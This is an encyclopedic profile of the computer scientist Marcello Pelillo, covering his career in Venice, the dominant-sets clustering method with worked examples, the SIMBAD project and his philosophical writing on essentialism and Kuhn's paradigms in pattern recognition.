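# Marcello Pelillo: pattern recognition researcher and philosopher of machine learning

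## Education, posts and standing in the field

Marcello Pelillo (born 1966) is an Italian computer scientist who works on computer vision, pattern recognition and machine learning. He is a full professor at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, where he has led a research group since 1995. He is best known among computer scientists for dominant sets, a way of defining and finding groups of similar objects. Since about 2011 he has also written and lectured on the philosophy of his field, particularly on machine learning's assumptions about categories and about inference from past cases to new ones.

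Pelillo's work in both pattern recognition and philosophy concerns what puts a thing in one category and not another, and what justifies a conclusion about a case nobody has examined yet. Philosophers have argued over both questions for centuries, and a program that learns to tell tumours from healthy tissue needs working answers to them. In *Through the Philosopher's Glass*, a lecture to a winter school in Trieste, Pelillo (2017) adapted a line from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to connect machine learning with epistemology, the theory of knowledge: "Machine learning is the continuation of epistemology by other means."

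In the same lecture he asked what a working scientist gets out of philosophy. He contrasted the physicists Albert Einstein, who thought science without epistemology "primitive and muddled", and Steven Weinberg, who expected no useful guidance from philosophers. Pelillo took his answer from the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, who compared philosophy to a stay in another culture, after which some of the customs at home no longer seem necessary. The custom Pelillo questions is the way his colleagues describe objects to a computer. He is hardly a neutral critic, since he builds the alternative, but he knows from practice where theர usual method fails.

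### Feature vectors, similarity and clustering

Pattern recognition is the field that builds machines to find regularities in data and sort things into classes, such as pen strokes into letters or scans into healthy and diseased. Machine learning is the study of programs that get better at a task by processing examples, without a programmer writing a rule for every case. The two fields overlap heavily, and Pelillo usually treats them together. Computer vision applies both to images and video.

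Before a program can learn anything about an object, somebody has to turn the object into data. The usual way is a feature vector, a list of numbers that records the object's measured properties. Take an apple that weighs 180 grams and measures 7 centimetres. Its feature vector is (180, 7), and those two numbers fix a point on a sheet of graph paper. With a hundred measurements the paper becomes a space of a hundred dimensions, but the geometry works in the same way. The similarity of two objects then follows from the distance between their points, which for two measurements is

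d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²).

Which items count as similar depends heavily on which properties the programmer measures, and how. Suppose a second apple has the vector (150, 7) and a lemon has (175, 10). The first apple is 30 units from the second apple but only about 5.8 from the lemon, so the lemon is its nearer neighbour. If the weights are in kilograms instead of grams, the distances become 0.03 and about 3, and the second apple is nearer. Practitioners have standard ways to fix this, for example rescaling every measurement to a common range. The example still shows that similarity, in this approach, results from earlier choices about features. Pelillo called it "a by-product" in the Trieste lecture.

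He also listed situations in which good feature vectors are hard to find. Medical records have gaps, and they mix numbers, such as blood pressure, with categories, such as blood group, with no obvious way to put both on one scale. A flat list of measurements tends to leave out how the parts of a shape are joined. In a social network, the data may consist only of links between people.

A similarity-based, or relational, approach starts with comparisons between objects rather than with their individual features. For example, listeners might score each pair of four pieces of music, A, B, C and D, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical). If they give A and B 0.9, C and D 0.8, and every other pair 0.1, the scores are enough to separate A and B from C and D, even though nobody has measured tempo or pitch or given the pieces positions in a space. Pelillo (2013), in *Similarity-Based Pattern Analysis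 and Recognition*, a volume he edited for Springer, presented methods of this kind as a growing challenge to a field that had mostly looked at objects in isolation. However, these methods can need far more input, since a thousand objects need only a thousand feature vectors but form 499,500 pairs, each of which needs a score.

Sorting the four pieces of music is a small example of clustering, which means dividing objects into groups when nobody has labelled them in advance. Clustering is a form of unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, the program trains on examples labelled with the right answer, such as scans marked as showing a tumour or not, so an engineer can count its mistakes on further labelled examples. Clustering has no labels to check the results against. If a fifth piece scores 0.5 with A and 0.5 with C, it might belong to either group or to neither, depending on what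 one means by a group. Pelillo's dominant sets are an attempt to define a group precisely.

### From Bari to Venice

Pelillo comes from Taranto, in southern Italy. According to his older University of Venice CV, he received his *laurea*, the Italian university degree, in computer science from the University of Bari in 1989, with highest honours. He spent about a year at IBM's Scientific Center in Rome and returned to Bari as an assistant professor in 1991. He moved to Ca' Foscari University in Venice in March 1995 and founded its Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition group that year.

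He travelled a good deal in the years that followed. The CV lists these visiting posts:

| Institution | Host | Period |
|---|---|---|
| University of York | Department of Computer Science | Summers of 1995 and 1996 |
| McGill University, Montreal | Center for Intelligent Machines | October–November 1995; December 2008–January 2009 |
| University of Vienna | Institute for statistics, operations research and computer methods | January 1997; June 1999 |
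| Yale University | Department of Computer Science | August 1997–January 1998; July–August 1998 |
| University College London | Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit | September 2000 |
| NICTA, Canberra (Australia's national centre for information technology research) | – | February 2009 |

Most of the stays were short, and only the first at Yale lasted about half a year. The hosts still give a fair idea of his interests, since they include computer scientists and specialists in optimisation and in the brain. Later biographies add three Chinese institutions: Wuhan University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and South China University of Technology.

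When he wrote the older CV, Pelillo was an associate professor and chaired the computer science school. He listed his research interests as vision, pattern recognition and machine learning, with an emphasis on optimisation, graphs and game theory, and did not mention philosophy. In a later University of Venice CV, where he dates his full professorship to June 2011, he added that he was "also interested in the philosophical aspects" of the field. This fits with his helping to organise a first workshop on philosophy and machine learning in 2011. He took up these questions in his mid-forties, after two decades of technical work.

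As of 2026 he remains a full professor in Ca' Foscari's Department of Environmental Sciences, Informatics and Statistics. The publications on his staff page, Ca' Foscari University of Venice's *Marcello Pelillo*, run up to that year and show that he still works on engineering as well as philosophy. He has worked with colleagues on reassembling broken frescoes from Pompeii, on finding particles in ice cores with neural networks, and on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a program learns from. A 2026 article on classifying graphs still uses dominant sets. He is also affiliated with the cultural heritage centre that the Italian Institute of Technology runs in Venice, according to IIT's *Marcello Pelillo*, and with the computer science department at Drexel University in Philadelphia.

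### The European Centre for Living Technology

For part of the 2010s Pelillo also directed the European Centre for Living Technology (ECLT), a research centre at Ca' Foscari. It opened in December 2004 with money from PACE, a European Union project on programmable artificial cells. "Living technology" means technology with some of the useful properties of living things. In *European Centre for Living Technology opens in Venice*, a notice from the European Commission's research news service, CORDIS, the centre's first directors argued that complicated machines are hard to design, prone to malfunction and usable only in carefully controlled settings. Organisms, they said, are far more complicated but can repair themselves, adapt and cope with surprises. The directors hoped to give artificial systems those abilities, from molecules up to human organisations.

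According to its home page, the European Centre for Living Technology (ECLT) is a consortium of 18 member institutions in Europe and beyond that studies technologies that organise themselves, adapt and evolve. When Pelillo presented the centre in Trieste, he added learning, perception and language to its subjects, and he named philosophy and sociology among its disciplines along with biology, physics and computer science. The centre's *Research* page includes an artificial intelligence unit that covers machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition and the social and ethical implications of AI, a range close to Pelillo's own interests.

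Pelillo was the centre's director for part of the middle and later 2010s and had left the post by the 2019–2020 academic year. None of the documents cited here gives the year he started. He was in office when he supplied the biography in *Marcello Pelillo, FIEEE, FIAPR*, from the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society of the engineers' association IEEE (IEEE SMC). That biography mentions talks from 2015 and upcoming conferences in 2017 and 2018. A version from about 2019 says "has directed" instead. By then, or very soon after, the physicist Achille Giacometti had taken over. As director, Giacometti signed the centre's *Nomina commissione giudicatrice*, a decree appointing a selection panel under a call of 15 October 2019. Pelillo's personal home page at the University of Venice, *Marcello Pelillo*, still lists him as director, but he wrote that text before October 2017 and does not seem to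 have updated it.

He stayed at the centre and led its part in AI4EU, a 2019–2021 European project to build a shared platform for AI tools, according to the centre's *ECLT past projects*. From September 2020 to August 2024 he led the centre's part in ELISE, a European network for machine learning research. In August 2026 he sat on the Science Board, which draws up the annual programme, while Giacometti shared the directorship with Rudolf Füchslin and Norman Packard. The centre's *People* page also lists Teresa Scantamburlo as a Fellow; she and Pelillo edited the essay collection *Machines We Trust* (2021).

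In 2017, during his years there, the ECLT was working on "Hume-Nash Machines", a Samsung-funded study of learning and recognition in context. The title joins his two interests by referring to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, and John Nash, a founder of modern game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

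### Honours

The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), a federation of national societies, elected Pelillo a Fellow in 2008. The IEEE made him a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, in 2013. Its citation credits him with "contributions to graph-theoretic and optimization-based approaches" in pattern recognition and computer vision. The IEEE SMC biographies mention both fellowships in one sentence and don't make clear which one the citation belongs to, but the database entry *Marcello Pelillo* on csauthors.net attributes it to the IEEE.

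The IEEE honoured him for his work with two approaches, which dominant sets combine. A graph-theoretic approach represents objects as points in a network, called a graph, and the relations between them as lines joining the points. Optimisation gives every possible answer a score and searches for the answer that scores best.

He was a Distinguished Lecturer of IEEE SMC for the 2016–2017 term, a role in which established researchers speak to a society's members. His subject was similarity-based pattern recognition. IEEE SMC's abstract describes a critical overview, from theory to practical applications, covering both supervised and unsupervised learning.

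The most recent biography, IEEE SMC's *Marcello Pelillo, Fellow IEEE, IAPR, AAIA*, adds a fellowship of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association (AAIA) and a 2023 listing as a "World's AI Top Scientist" by an industry alliance. It gives no award citation for either, so they are weaker evidence of what his peers value in him. The only award citation on record is for technical work, so his standing as a philosopher of machine learning has to rest on his essays.

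### Journals and conferences

Pelillo has sat on the boards of two of the main journals in his field, *Pattern Recognition* and *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. He also edited special issues for both, on energy minimisation in 2000 and again in 2003–2004, and on graph algorithms in computer vision in 2001. In October 2025, Frontiers still listed him as chief editor of the computer vision section of *Frontiers in Computer Science*.

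In May 1997, two years after arriving in Venice, Pelillo co-chaired the programme of the first EMMCVPR there, a workshop on energy minimisation methods in computer vision and pattern recognition. In these methods, the researcher writes a formula that gives a low value to plausible interpretations of an image and a high value to implausible ones. The computer then looks for the interpretation with the lowest value, or "energy", a term borrowed from physics. The workshop became a series, with later meetings in York, the south of France, Lisbon and Florida, and returned to Venice for its twentieth anniversary. A month after the first meeting, he co-chaired another in Trieste on the maximum clique problem, which is to find the largest group in a network in which every member is linked to every other. Dominant sets extend a closely related idea to networks whose links vary in strength.

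He started the International Workshop on Computer Vision in 2008. He was a General Chair of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), among the largest meetings in the discipline, in Venice in 2017, and a programme chair of the IAPR's main conference, ICPR, for 2020. The series closest to his own research is SIMBAD, on similarity-based pattern analysis and recognition, which he launched in 2011. He also coordinated a European project of the same name, on how to learn from similarities when no satisfactory features are available.

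## Grouping objects by similarity: dominant sets and game theory

Pelillo and his Venice colleague Massimiliano Pavan began with a definition of a single group, the dominant set, whereas many clustering methods require the user to choose the number of groups and then divide the data into that number. They introduced the dominant set at a conference in 2003 and published the journal version, *Dominant sets and pairwise clustering*, in 2007.

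The method starts from a table of similarities, A, with one row and one column per object. The entry aᵢⱼ is the similarity between objects i and j, and the diagonal is all zeros, so an object's similarity to itself does not count. In lecture slides also titled *Dominant Sets and Pairwise Clustering*, Pelillo gives two criteria for a cluster. Its objects should be highly similar to one another and highly dissimilar to those outside it.

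### From cliques to dominant sets

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the table describes a network in which two objects are linked when their similarity is 1. A natural strict definition of a cluster is then a maximal clique, a group in which every two objects are linked and no outside object is linked to all of them. Most real similarities come in degrees, so earlier researchers picked a cutoff and treated everything above it as a link. With a cutoff of 0.5, similarities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. In *A New Graph-Theoretic Approach to Clustering and Segmentation* (2003), Pavan and Pelillo looked for a version of the clique that preserves these differences in degree.

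They built on a 1965 result by the mathematicians Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus. Give each object a weight xᵢ, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1, and look for the weights that maximise

x′Ax = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

If we draw two objects independently, picking each object i with probability equal to its weight xᵢ, then x′Ax is their expected similarity. Weight on an object that resembles nothing else lowers this score. Putting all the weight on one object gives a score of zero, because drawing the same object twice counts as zero similarity. In a network where every similarity is 0 or 1, a clique of k objects with equal weights scores 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.9 for ten objects. Motzkin and Straus showed that no choice of weights in such a network scores higher than equal weights on the largest clique.

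Pavan and Pelillo kept the formula and let the similarities vary in strength. They also defined the dominant set directly, without any optimisation. Their definition uses a number w_S(i), which compares object i's similarity to the rest of a group S with the similarities inside that rest. For a group of one, the number is 1. For a larger group, write R for S without i. Then

w_S(i) = Σ_{j in R} [aⱼᵢ − (average similarity of j to R)] × w_R(j),

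where the average includes j's zero similarity to itself. A group is dominant if this number is positive for every member and would be negative for any outsider that joined. (A further technical condition is that the numbers have a positive total in every subset of the group.)

Suppose objects 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, and object 3 has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. In the group {1, 2}, each member's number is 0.9 and its average similarity to the group is 0.45. Adding object 3 would give it a negative number, 2 × (0.1 − 0.45) × 0.9 = −0.63, so {1, 2} is dominant without it. The group {1, 3} is not dominant, because adding object 2 would give it a positive number, 0.09.

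Their main theorem is that, apart from some degenerate cases, dominant sets are exactly the groups that have positive weight at a strict local maximum of x′Ax, where any small change in the weights lowers the score. When all similarities are 0 or 1, dominant sets reduce to maximal cliques in a slightly stricter sense than usual.

### How the computer finds a cluster

Fifty objects have more than a quadrillion subsets, so testing each one is out of the question. The theorem lets a program adjust the weights gradually instead. Pavan and Pelillo used replicator dynamics, an equation that biologists use for the changing shares of competing types in a population:

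xᵢ(new) = xᵢ (Ax)ᵢ / x′Ax.

Here (Ax)ᵢ is object i's average similarity to the collection under the current weights, and x′Ax is the overall average. Objects that do better than average gain weight and the others lose it. From equal weights, the three objects develop as follows:

| Step | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | x′Ax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.388 |
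| 2 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.021 | 0.435 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

Objects 1 and 2 form the cluster. As long as the table is symmetric, the score rises at every step until the weights settle. Equal weights are the usual starting point because they give no object an advantage and because an object whose weight starts at zero stays at zero. The final weights show how strongly each object belongs to the cluster, and the final score measures how cohesive the cluster is. To find the next cluster, the program removes the first cluster's objects and starts again, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

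### Why a cluster is also an equilibrium

The same mathematics describes a game in which two players each choose an object without seeing the other's choice. Each player's payoff is the similarity between the two objects, or zero if both chose the same one. Each player therefore wants to choose an object that is similar to whatever the other is likely to choose, but not the same object.

Suppose both players always toss a coin to choose between objects 1 and 2. Against such an opponent, choosing object 1 or 2 yields 0.45 on average, and choosing object 3 yields 0.1. Neither player can gain by changing plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also stable, because if some players in a large population start to favour object 1, object 2 becomes the better reply and the population returns to an even split. Evolutionary game theorists call such a plan an evolutionarily stable strategy. In 2006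 Andrea Torsello, Samuel Rota Bulò and Pelillo proved that these strategies and dominant sets correspond one to one.

The game also covers asymmetric similarities. People may judge that a sketch resembles a finished painting more than the painting resembles the sketch. The players' payoffs keep the two similarities separate, whereas the formula x′Ax adds them together and loses the difference.

### Experiments on images and radar data

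The 2007 article illustrates the method with sets of points and with image segmentation, the division of a picture into meaningful regions. In the early image tests, described in the 2003 paper, each pixel was an object, and pixels of similar brightness or colour had high similarity. The five small pictures, of roughly 10,000 to 11,200 pixels each, included a baseball game, a weather radar image and the Eiffel Tower at night. The program usually ran no more than three update steps per cluster. Once it had grouped 90% of the pixels, it stopped forming clusters and assigned each remaining pixel to the nearest one. An average run took a few seconds on a 750 MHz Pentium III.

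In the baseball picture, the program separated the grass from the back wall, which several rival methods had not done, but it merged one player's helmet with the wall. Pavan and Pelillo judged these results by eye and gave no accuracy scores, so the pictures show that the method works but not that it works better than others.

A year later, in *Efficient Out-of-Sample Extension of Dominant-Set Clusters* (2004), Pavan and Pelillo clustered 351 readings from a database on the ionosphere. The readings belong to two known classes, which the researchers used only to check the result. Dominant sets put 72.7% of the readings in the right class, against 72.4% for normalized cut, a leading method that divides a network by cutting its weaker links. The difference amounts to one reading, so on this evidence the two methods were equally good.

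Other researchers soon adopted the method. Pelillo's slides list uses from 2005 to 2007 in finding binding sites on proteins, spotting unusual activity in video and detecting malicious activity on the internet. Later applications cited in *Replicator Equation* (2017) include tracking people across several cameras and working out where a photograph was taken.

### Limits and replies

The most obvious limit is the amount of computation. Each replicator step uses the whole table, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the work. A picture of 481 by 321 pixels has about 12 billion pairs. In 2004, Pavan and Pelillo proposed clustering a small sample and then assigning the remaining objects one by one. A new object joins a cluster if its weighted average similarity to the members exceeds the cluster's score. In the three-object example, that score is 0.45, so a new object with similarities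 of 0.6 and 0.4 to objects 1 and 2 would join. On the weather radar image, a sample of 0.5% of the pixels gave almost the same regions as the full run and was 15 times faster. On the ionosphere data, a 40% sample did slightly better than the full set, at 73.4%.

*Fast population game dynamics for dominant sets and other quadratic optimization problems* later introduced a different update rule, called infection and immunization dynamics. It treats the current weights as a population that a better-performing alternative can "infect". Each step shifts weight towards one such alternative until it no longer has an advantage, at which point the population is immune to it. Because a step changes only the balance between one object and the rest, it needs just one column of the similarity table, and the work per step grows in proportion to the number of objects. Tripodi and Pelillo (2016), in *Document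 Clustering Games in Static and Dynamic Scenarios*, describe it as no less accurate than replicator dynamics. The method still requires computing and storing a similarity for every pair of objects.

The choice of similarity measure is harder to avoid. The dominant-set algorithm needs no parameters, which Tripodi and Pelillo count as an advantage, but the similarity measure usually does. In their 2003 experiments, Pavan and Pelillo defined the similarity of two pixels as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is their difference in brightness or colour and σ sets how fast similarity falls as d grows. They used a different σ for each picture, from 0.1 to 0.325. For two pixels 0.2 apart, the similarity is about 0.02 when σ is 0.1 and 0.68 when σ is 0.325. Tripodi and Pelillo also set σ by experiment. The user no longer chooses the number of clusters directly, but the choice of σ can still affect it.

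Dominant sets also favour compact clusters, as Zemene and Pelillo acknowledge in *Path-Based Dominant-Set Clustering* (2015). In a long chain of objects, each may resemble its neighbours while the two ends have nothing in common. A person sees one curved line, but the chain is far from being a clique. In his slides, Pelillo addresses this by replacing A with A + A² + … + Aⁿ. The added terms count indirect connections, so two distant objects become similar if a path of similar objects joins them. The 2015 paper develops a path-based method for finding clusters of any shape against a noisy background.

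Finally, the program finds clusters one at a time, removing each before it searches for the next. A group that is dominant among the remaining objects might not be dominant in the full collection, where a removed object could have joined it. One alternative is to find all the dominant sets of the full collection and let them overlap. Tripodi and Pelillo tried another for text, using dominant sets to find a few core documents for each topic and then a game to assign the rest. Each document is a player that chooses a cluster and earns a payoff when similar documents choose the same one. The core documents never change their choice, while the others start undecided and adjust their choices to those of similar documents. New documents can be added later without repeating the whole process, which is useful for news or email. Tripodi and Pelillo tested the method on 13 collections and reported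 that it performed well against other document-clustering algorithms.

### Groups of three or more

Some patterns cannot be detected by comparing objects two at a time. For example, any two points lie on a straight line, so a program that looks for lines has to compare at least three points at a time. In *A game-theoretic approach to hypergraph clustering*, Rota Bulò and Pelillo extended the method to hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join three or more objects.

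When objects are compared three at a time, the game has three players. Each chooses an object, and all receive a payoff that reflects how well the three objects go together. A cluster is again a stable equilibrium. The score to maximise now multiplies three weights at a time instead of two, and a similar update rule raises it at every step. The input is much larger, since a thousand objects form about 166 million triples.

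### SIMBAD and Hume-Nash Machines

Dominant sets became part of a larger programme, SIMBAD, a European project that Pelillo coordinated from April 2008 to September 2011. Six universities and research institutes took part, and the EU contributed EUR 1.65 million, according to CORDIS's *Extending the frontiers of artificial intelligence*. In his *Final project report*, Pelillo (2011) organised the work around how to obtain good similarities for objects such as graphs and how to learn from those similarities.

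Useful similarities often break the rules of geometry. A picture of a rider may closely match both a picture of a person and a picture of a horse, even though those two hardly match each other. No arrangement of points on a map can put the rider very near both while keeping them far apart. Researchers can correct the numbers until they fit a geometric space, or use a method that works on the uncorrected numbers, such as game-theoretic clustering. In a chapter of Pelillo's 2013 book on the project, Robert Duin, Elżbieta Pękalska and Marco Loog found real data sets in which the non-geometric part held information essential for good classification, which correction would have removed.

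The partners tested their methods on tissue images of kidney cancer and on brain scans of people with schizophrenia and other psychoses. Pelillo thought the project had exceeded its expectations, but he wrote in the book that the similarity-based approach was still far from seriously challenging the traditional one.

The later Hume-Nash Machines project applied game theory to classification, where the categories already exist. A standard classifier gives similar objects the same label. The talk abstract *Hume-Nash Machines* instead proposes "Hume's similarity principle", that similar objects should go to similar categories. For example, if a photograph resembles pictures of dogs, "wolf" is a more reasonable answer than "lorry", even if both are wrong. The possible labels compete in a game whose payoffs depend on the similarities between objects and between categories, and the program looks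 for an equilibrium.

In 2020, Pelillo, Vittorio Murino and others released *DSLib*, the first official open-source code for dominant sets, 17 years after the first paper. Pelillo has since worked on graph clustering and, in 2025, on reassembling broken objects. Reassembly is also a relational problem, since the right place for a fragment depends on how it fits the others.

### Relations instead of essences

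The priority these methods give to relations is also central to Pelillo's case against essentialism, the view that a thing belongs to its category because of certain defining properties. In the introduction to the SIMBAD book, he presents similarity-based methods as a move away from essentialism and writes that for its opponents "what really matters is relations, not essences". He includes game-theoretic clustering among these methods but does not name dominant sets there. He also leaves open how far the history of other sciences is a guide for machine learning.

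The philosophy probably came after the method, since Pavan and Pelillo argued only from cliques and optimisation in their 2003 paper. The experiments fit the philosophy only in part. A dominant set depends only on the relations in the table, but in these experiments the relations were calculated from features. Pavan and Pelillo calculated the similarity of pixels from their brightness or colour, and Tripodi and Pelillo calculated the similarity of documents from their words.

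## Is machine learning a science, and what does it assume about categories?

In December 2011, three months after the SIMBAD project ended, Pelillo and four colleagues organised a one-day workshop on philosophical questions in Spain's Sierra Nevada. It was part of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences. In their announcement, *Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Pelillo, Buhmann and colleagues argued that computers had given an old kind of question a new form. Instead of asking for a definition of a dog, researchers now ask for a procedure to recognise one, which might work even if nobody can define a dog.

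The organisers also argued that a technical field should care about philosophy. They wrote that early machine learning researchers had taken a real interest in it, but that their successors had turned almost entirely to algorithms and applications. They accepted that ignoring philosophy saves time while a field is advancing quickly but, citing the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, added that doing so can also delay or prevent real progress. Pelillo gave the same reason in nearly the same words in 2015. He did not name a delay that this neglect had caused in machine learning, though his argument about essentialism comes closest to an example.

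The ten talks in the printed programme (NIPS, 2011) were mostly about induction, probability and causation. None had essentialism in its title, although the organisers had suggested it as a topic. The philosopher David Corfield, one of the two invited speakers, had spent over two years working alongside a machine-learning group. In *Back from NIPS 2011*, Corfield (2011) recalls arguing that learning involves much more than sorting things into classes and predicting quantities. Early modern scientists, for example, had to learn to trust instruments and to describe nature in mathematics. He thought the formation of new concepts especially important. His criticism also applies to similarity-based methods, since most of them sort objects into groups too.

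### A thesis and a special issue

Pelillo supervised the doctoral thesis of Teresa Scantamburlo, who had trained in philosophy. In the thesis, *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (2014), she tried to recover the early researchers' interest in philosophy. Two of its four chapters grew out of work with Pelillo and set out the arguments below at length.

For another chapter she spent part of 2012 at Cardiff University with Ulrike Hahn and Todd Bailey, comparing how psychologists and computer scientists model categorisation. She tested two psychological models of how people group objects against two clustering methods, one of them dominant sets. The clustering methods needed less adjustment to handle the psychologists' data, but the psychological models came with an explanation of the groupings they predicted.

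Pelillo then edited a special issue of *Pattern Recognition Letters*. In his editorial, *Special Issue on Philosophical Aspects of Pattern Recognition*, Pelillo (2015) reports 19 submissions and nine accepted papers. The reviewers included professional philosophers and pattern recognition researchers with an interest in philosophy. Gavin Brown borrowed the physicist Freeman Dyson's division of scientists into unifiers and diversifiers, and concluded that most people in the field are a bit of both. Christian Hennig argued that what counts as a "true" cluster depends on the context and the purpose of the clustering. If he is right, no single definition of a cluster, including Pelillo's, can suit every case.

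### Science or engineering?

Pelillo wrote the first article in the issue with Scantamburlo and Viola Schiaffonati of the Politecnico di Milano. *Pattern recognition between science and engineering* (2015) argues that the boundary between science and engineering is more blurred than people commonly think. The three had presented an earlier version, *Computer Science between Science and Technology* (2013), at a conference in Paris. The article has had little influence so far, with three Scopus citations according to its record in the University of Trieste's repository.

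They were reopening an old dispute over whether pattern recognition is science or engineering. Theo Pavlidis, a pioneer of the field, considered it pure engineering, since its practitioners build machines that read documents or count blood cells. He thought it futile to look for general techniques for solving every problem. Duin and Pękalska (2007) argued in *The Science of Pattern Recognition. Achievements and Perspectives* that building systems that imitate human recognition also yields scientific understanding of what recognition requires.

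The traditional view is that science aims at truth and engineering at usefulness. Scantamburlo questions both parts of this view, starting with engineering. The philosopher Mario Bunge divided technological theories into two kinds. Substantive theories apply existing science, as when engineers use the theory of gravitation to plan a spacecraft launch. Operative theories grow out of practical problems, as queueing theory did. They borrow little from physics or biology, but they use idealised models and make testable predictions. On Bunge's account, engineers therefore produce theories of their own.

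Her example from pattern recognition is the kernel method. Suppose a program has to separate the numbers −1 and 1 from the number 0. No single cutoff on the line will do it. If each number x gets a second coordinate, x², the points become (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. The program doesn't even have to calculate the new coordinates, because many methods need only the dot product of each pair of points, which the formula

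k(x, y) = xy + x²y²

gives directly. This formula is a kernel. The saving is trivial here, but a kernel can stand in for a space with thousands of dimensions or infinitely many. Pattern recognition researchers developed kernel methods for practical problems of this kind, although they drew on mathematics that was decades old.

On the scientific side, Scantamburlo draws on the philosopher Larry Laudan, who described science as problem solving. In his view, a theory can solve a problem whether or not it is true. Ptolemy's theory that planets move on small circles, which themselves travel on larger ones, solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Researchers in pattern recognition judge theories in much the same way. Scantamburlo cites evolutionary game theory, which clustering methods such as dominant sets use whether or not it explains how recognition works.

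Neural networks are the main historical example. Researchers first built them to study and imitate the brain. Interest revived when backpropagation, a procedure for training networks with several layers, gave impressive results on practical tasks such as reading postal codes. By then few researchers thought the networks were realistic models of the brain. Pavlidis joked that they might model only the brains of people who sincerely believed the networks were brain models. This success later prompted new scientific work on learning. Pelillo and his co-authors call this kind of exchange a "circular, symbiotic relationship".

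Bunge and Laudan make a good case that engineers theorise and scientists solve problems, but that does not make a particular piece of machine learning scientific in the sense of explaining anything. Bunge warned that practical success is no measure of a theory's truth. Scantamburlo concedes, in her chapter on psychology, that researchers in pattern recognition pay less attention to explanation, which for Laudan is where scientific problems begin. Corfield reported in 2011, for example, that researchers had found ways to train networks with many layers using "a whole bunch of tricks", and that it was not at all clear why they worked. At the same conference the mathematician Stéphane Mallat offered an explanation. The symbiosis is therefore easier to see in the history of the field than in a typical paper reporting a better score.

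### Two senses of "paradigm"

At a 2013 conference in Turin, Pelillo and Scantamburlo asked whether machine learning was a mature field. The last chapter of Scantamburlo's thesis is based on their paper and applies the same question to pattern recognition.

Pelillo and Scantamburlo took their idea of maturity from Kuhn, who held that a field matures when its members share a paradigm. The members then spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within that paradigm. If too many puzzles resist solution, the field enters a crisis, which ends when researchers adopt a new paradigm. Maturity in this sense depends little on careful experiments or on being right. Pelillo and Scantamburlo point out that Aristotle's physics was as mature as today's by this standard.

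Kuhn later admitted that he had used "paradigm" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an achievement that later researchers take as a model, as physicists did with Newton's mechanics. In the broad sense, it is all the beliefs, values and assumptions that a scientific community shares.

Machine learning easily counts as mature in the narrow sense, because neural networks, kernel methods and several other successes have each attracted a large following. Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* uses Kuhn's ideas to study a larger change of this kind, the rise of methods that learn from data.

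On his blog, 37steps, SIMBAD partner Robert Duin describes the fall and return of neural networks as two further paradigm shifts. Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron, a simple early network, could not solve some problems that look easy. A single unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. One problem it cannot solve is to output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must exceed t, and t cannot be negative, because the unit must output no when both inputs are off. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds t, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but researchers found them hard to train. Duin says neural networks took almost 25 years to return to pattern recognition.

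The broad sense is harder to apply, because researchers rarely state the assumptions they share. Scantamburlo and Pelillo look first at the field's common vocabulary, such as "feature vector" and "feature space", and then at the worldview behind it, which they identify as essentialism. They conclude that the field is reasonably mature in this sense too, but that a shift towards similarity may have begun. The choice of sense mainly affects the history, since the field has had several successive paradigms in the narrow sense but only one, very old paradigm in the broad sense.

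Pelillo and Scantamburlo admit that Kuhn's scheme fits pattern recognition imperfectly, because he expected one paradigm at a time and no single paradigm has guided everyone in the field. Duin and Pękalska, in *Four approaches to pattern recognition*, also describe "schools" whose members start from different assumptions. Pelillo and Scantamburlo suggest that the accounts of later philosophers such as Laudan might fit the field better, since they allow for several competing research traditions.

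### From features to essences

Aristotle distinguished a thing's essential properties from its accidental ones. A triangle must have three sides but need not be red. Pelillo and Scantamburlo see essentialism of this kind in the search for good features. They quote Satosi Watanabe, an early theorist of the field, who wrote that "under all works of pattern recognition lies tacitly the Aristotelian view".

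They attribute two habits to essentialism, one of which is the reliance on feature vectors. But Pelillo (2014) himself grants, in *Advances in Similarity-Based Pattern Analysis and Recognition*, that features give researchers access to a wide range of tools from statistics, geometry and optimisation. That is a simpler explanation, because a researcher could use feature vectors for that reason alone and have no view about essences.

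The other habit is to look at each object in isolation, even though context often determines what an object is. The same handwritten mark can be the letter B between A and C, and the number 13 between 12 and 14. Researchers used such clues in early work on reading printed characters, and interest in them peaked in computer vision in the 1980s. Pelillo and Scantamburlo say these efforts faded mainly because statistical learning theory proved so elegant and powerful, an explanation that does not require essentialism either.

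Their broader argument is that three other disciplines made progress after giving up essences:

- **Physics.** In the 1920s Percy Bridgman, influenced by Einstein, proposed defining physical concepts by the operations used to measure them. Two distant events are simultaneous for an observer, for instance, if light from both reaches a point midway between them at the same moment.
- **Biology.** Before Darwin, naturalists generally treated a species as a fixed type. After him they came to see it as a varied population that changes over time.
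- **Psychology.** Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games have no single property in common, only overlapping resemblances. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, so that a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin.

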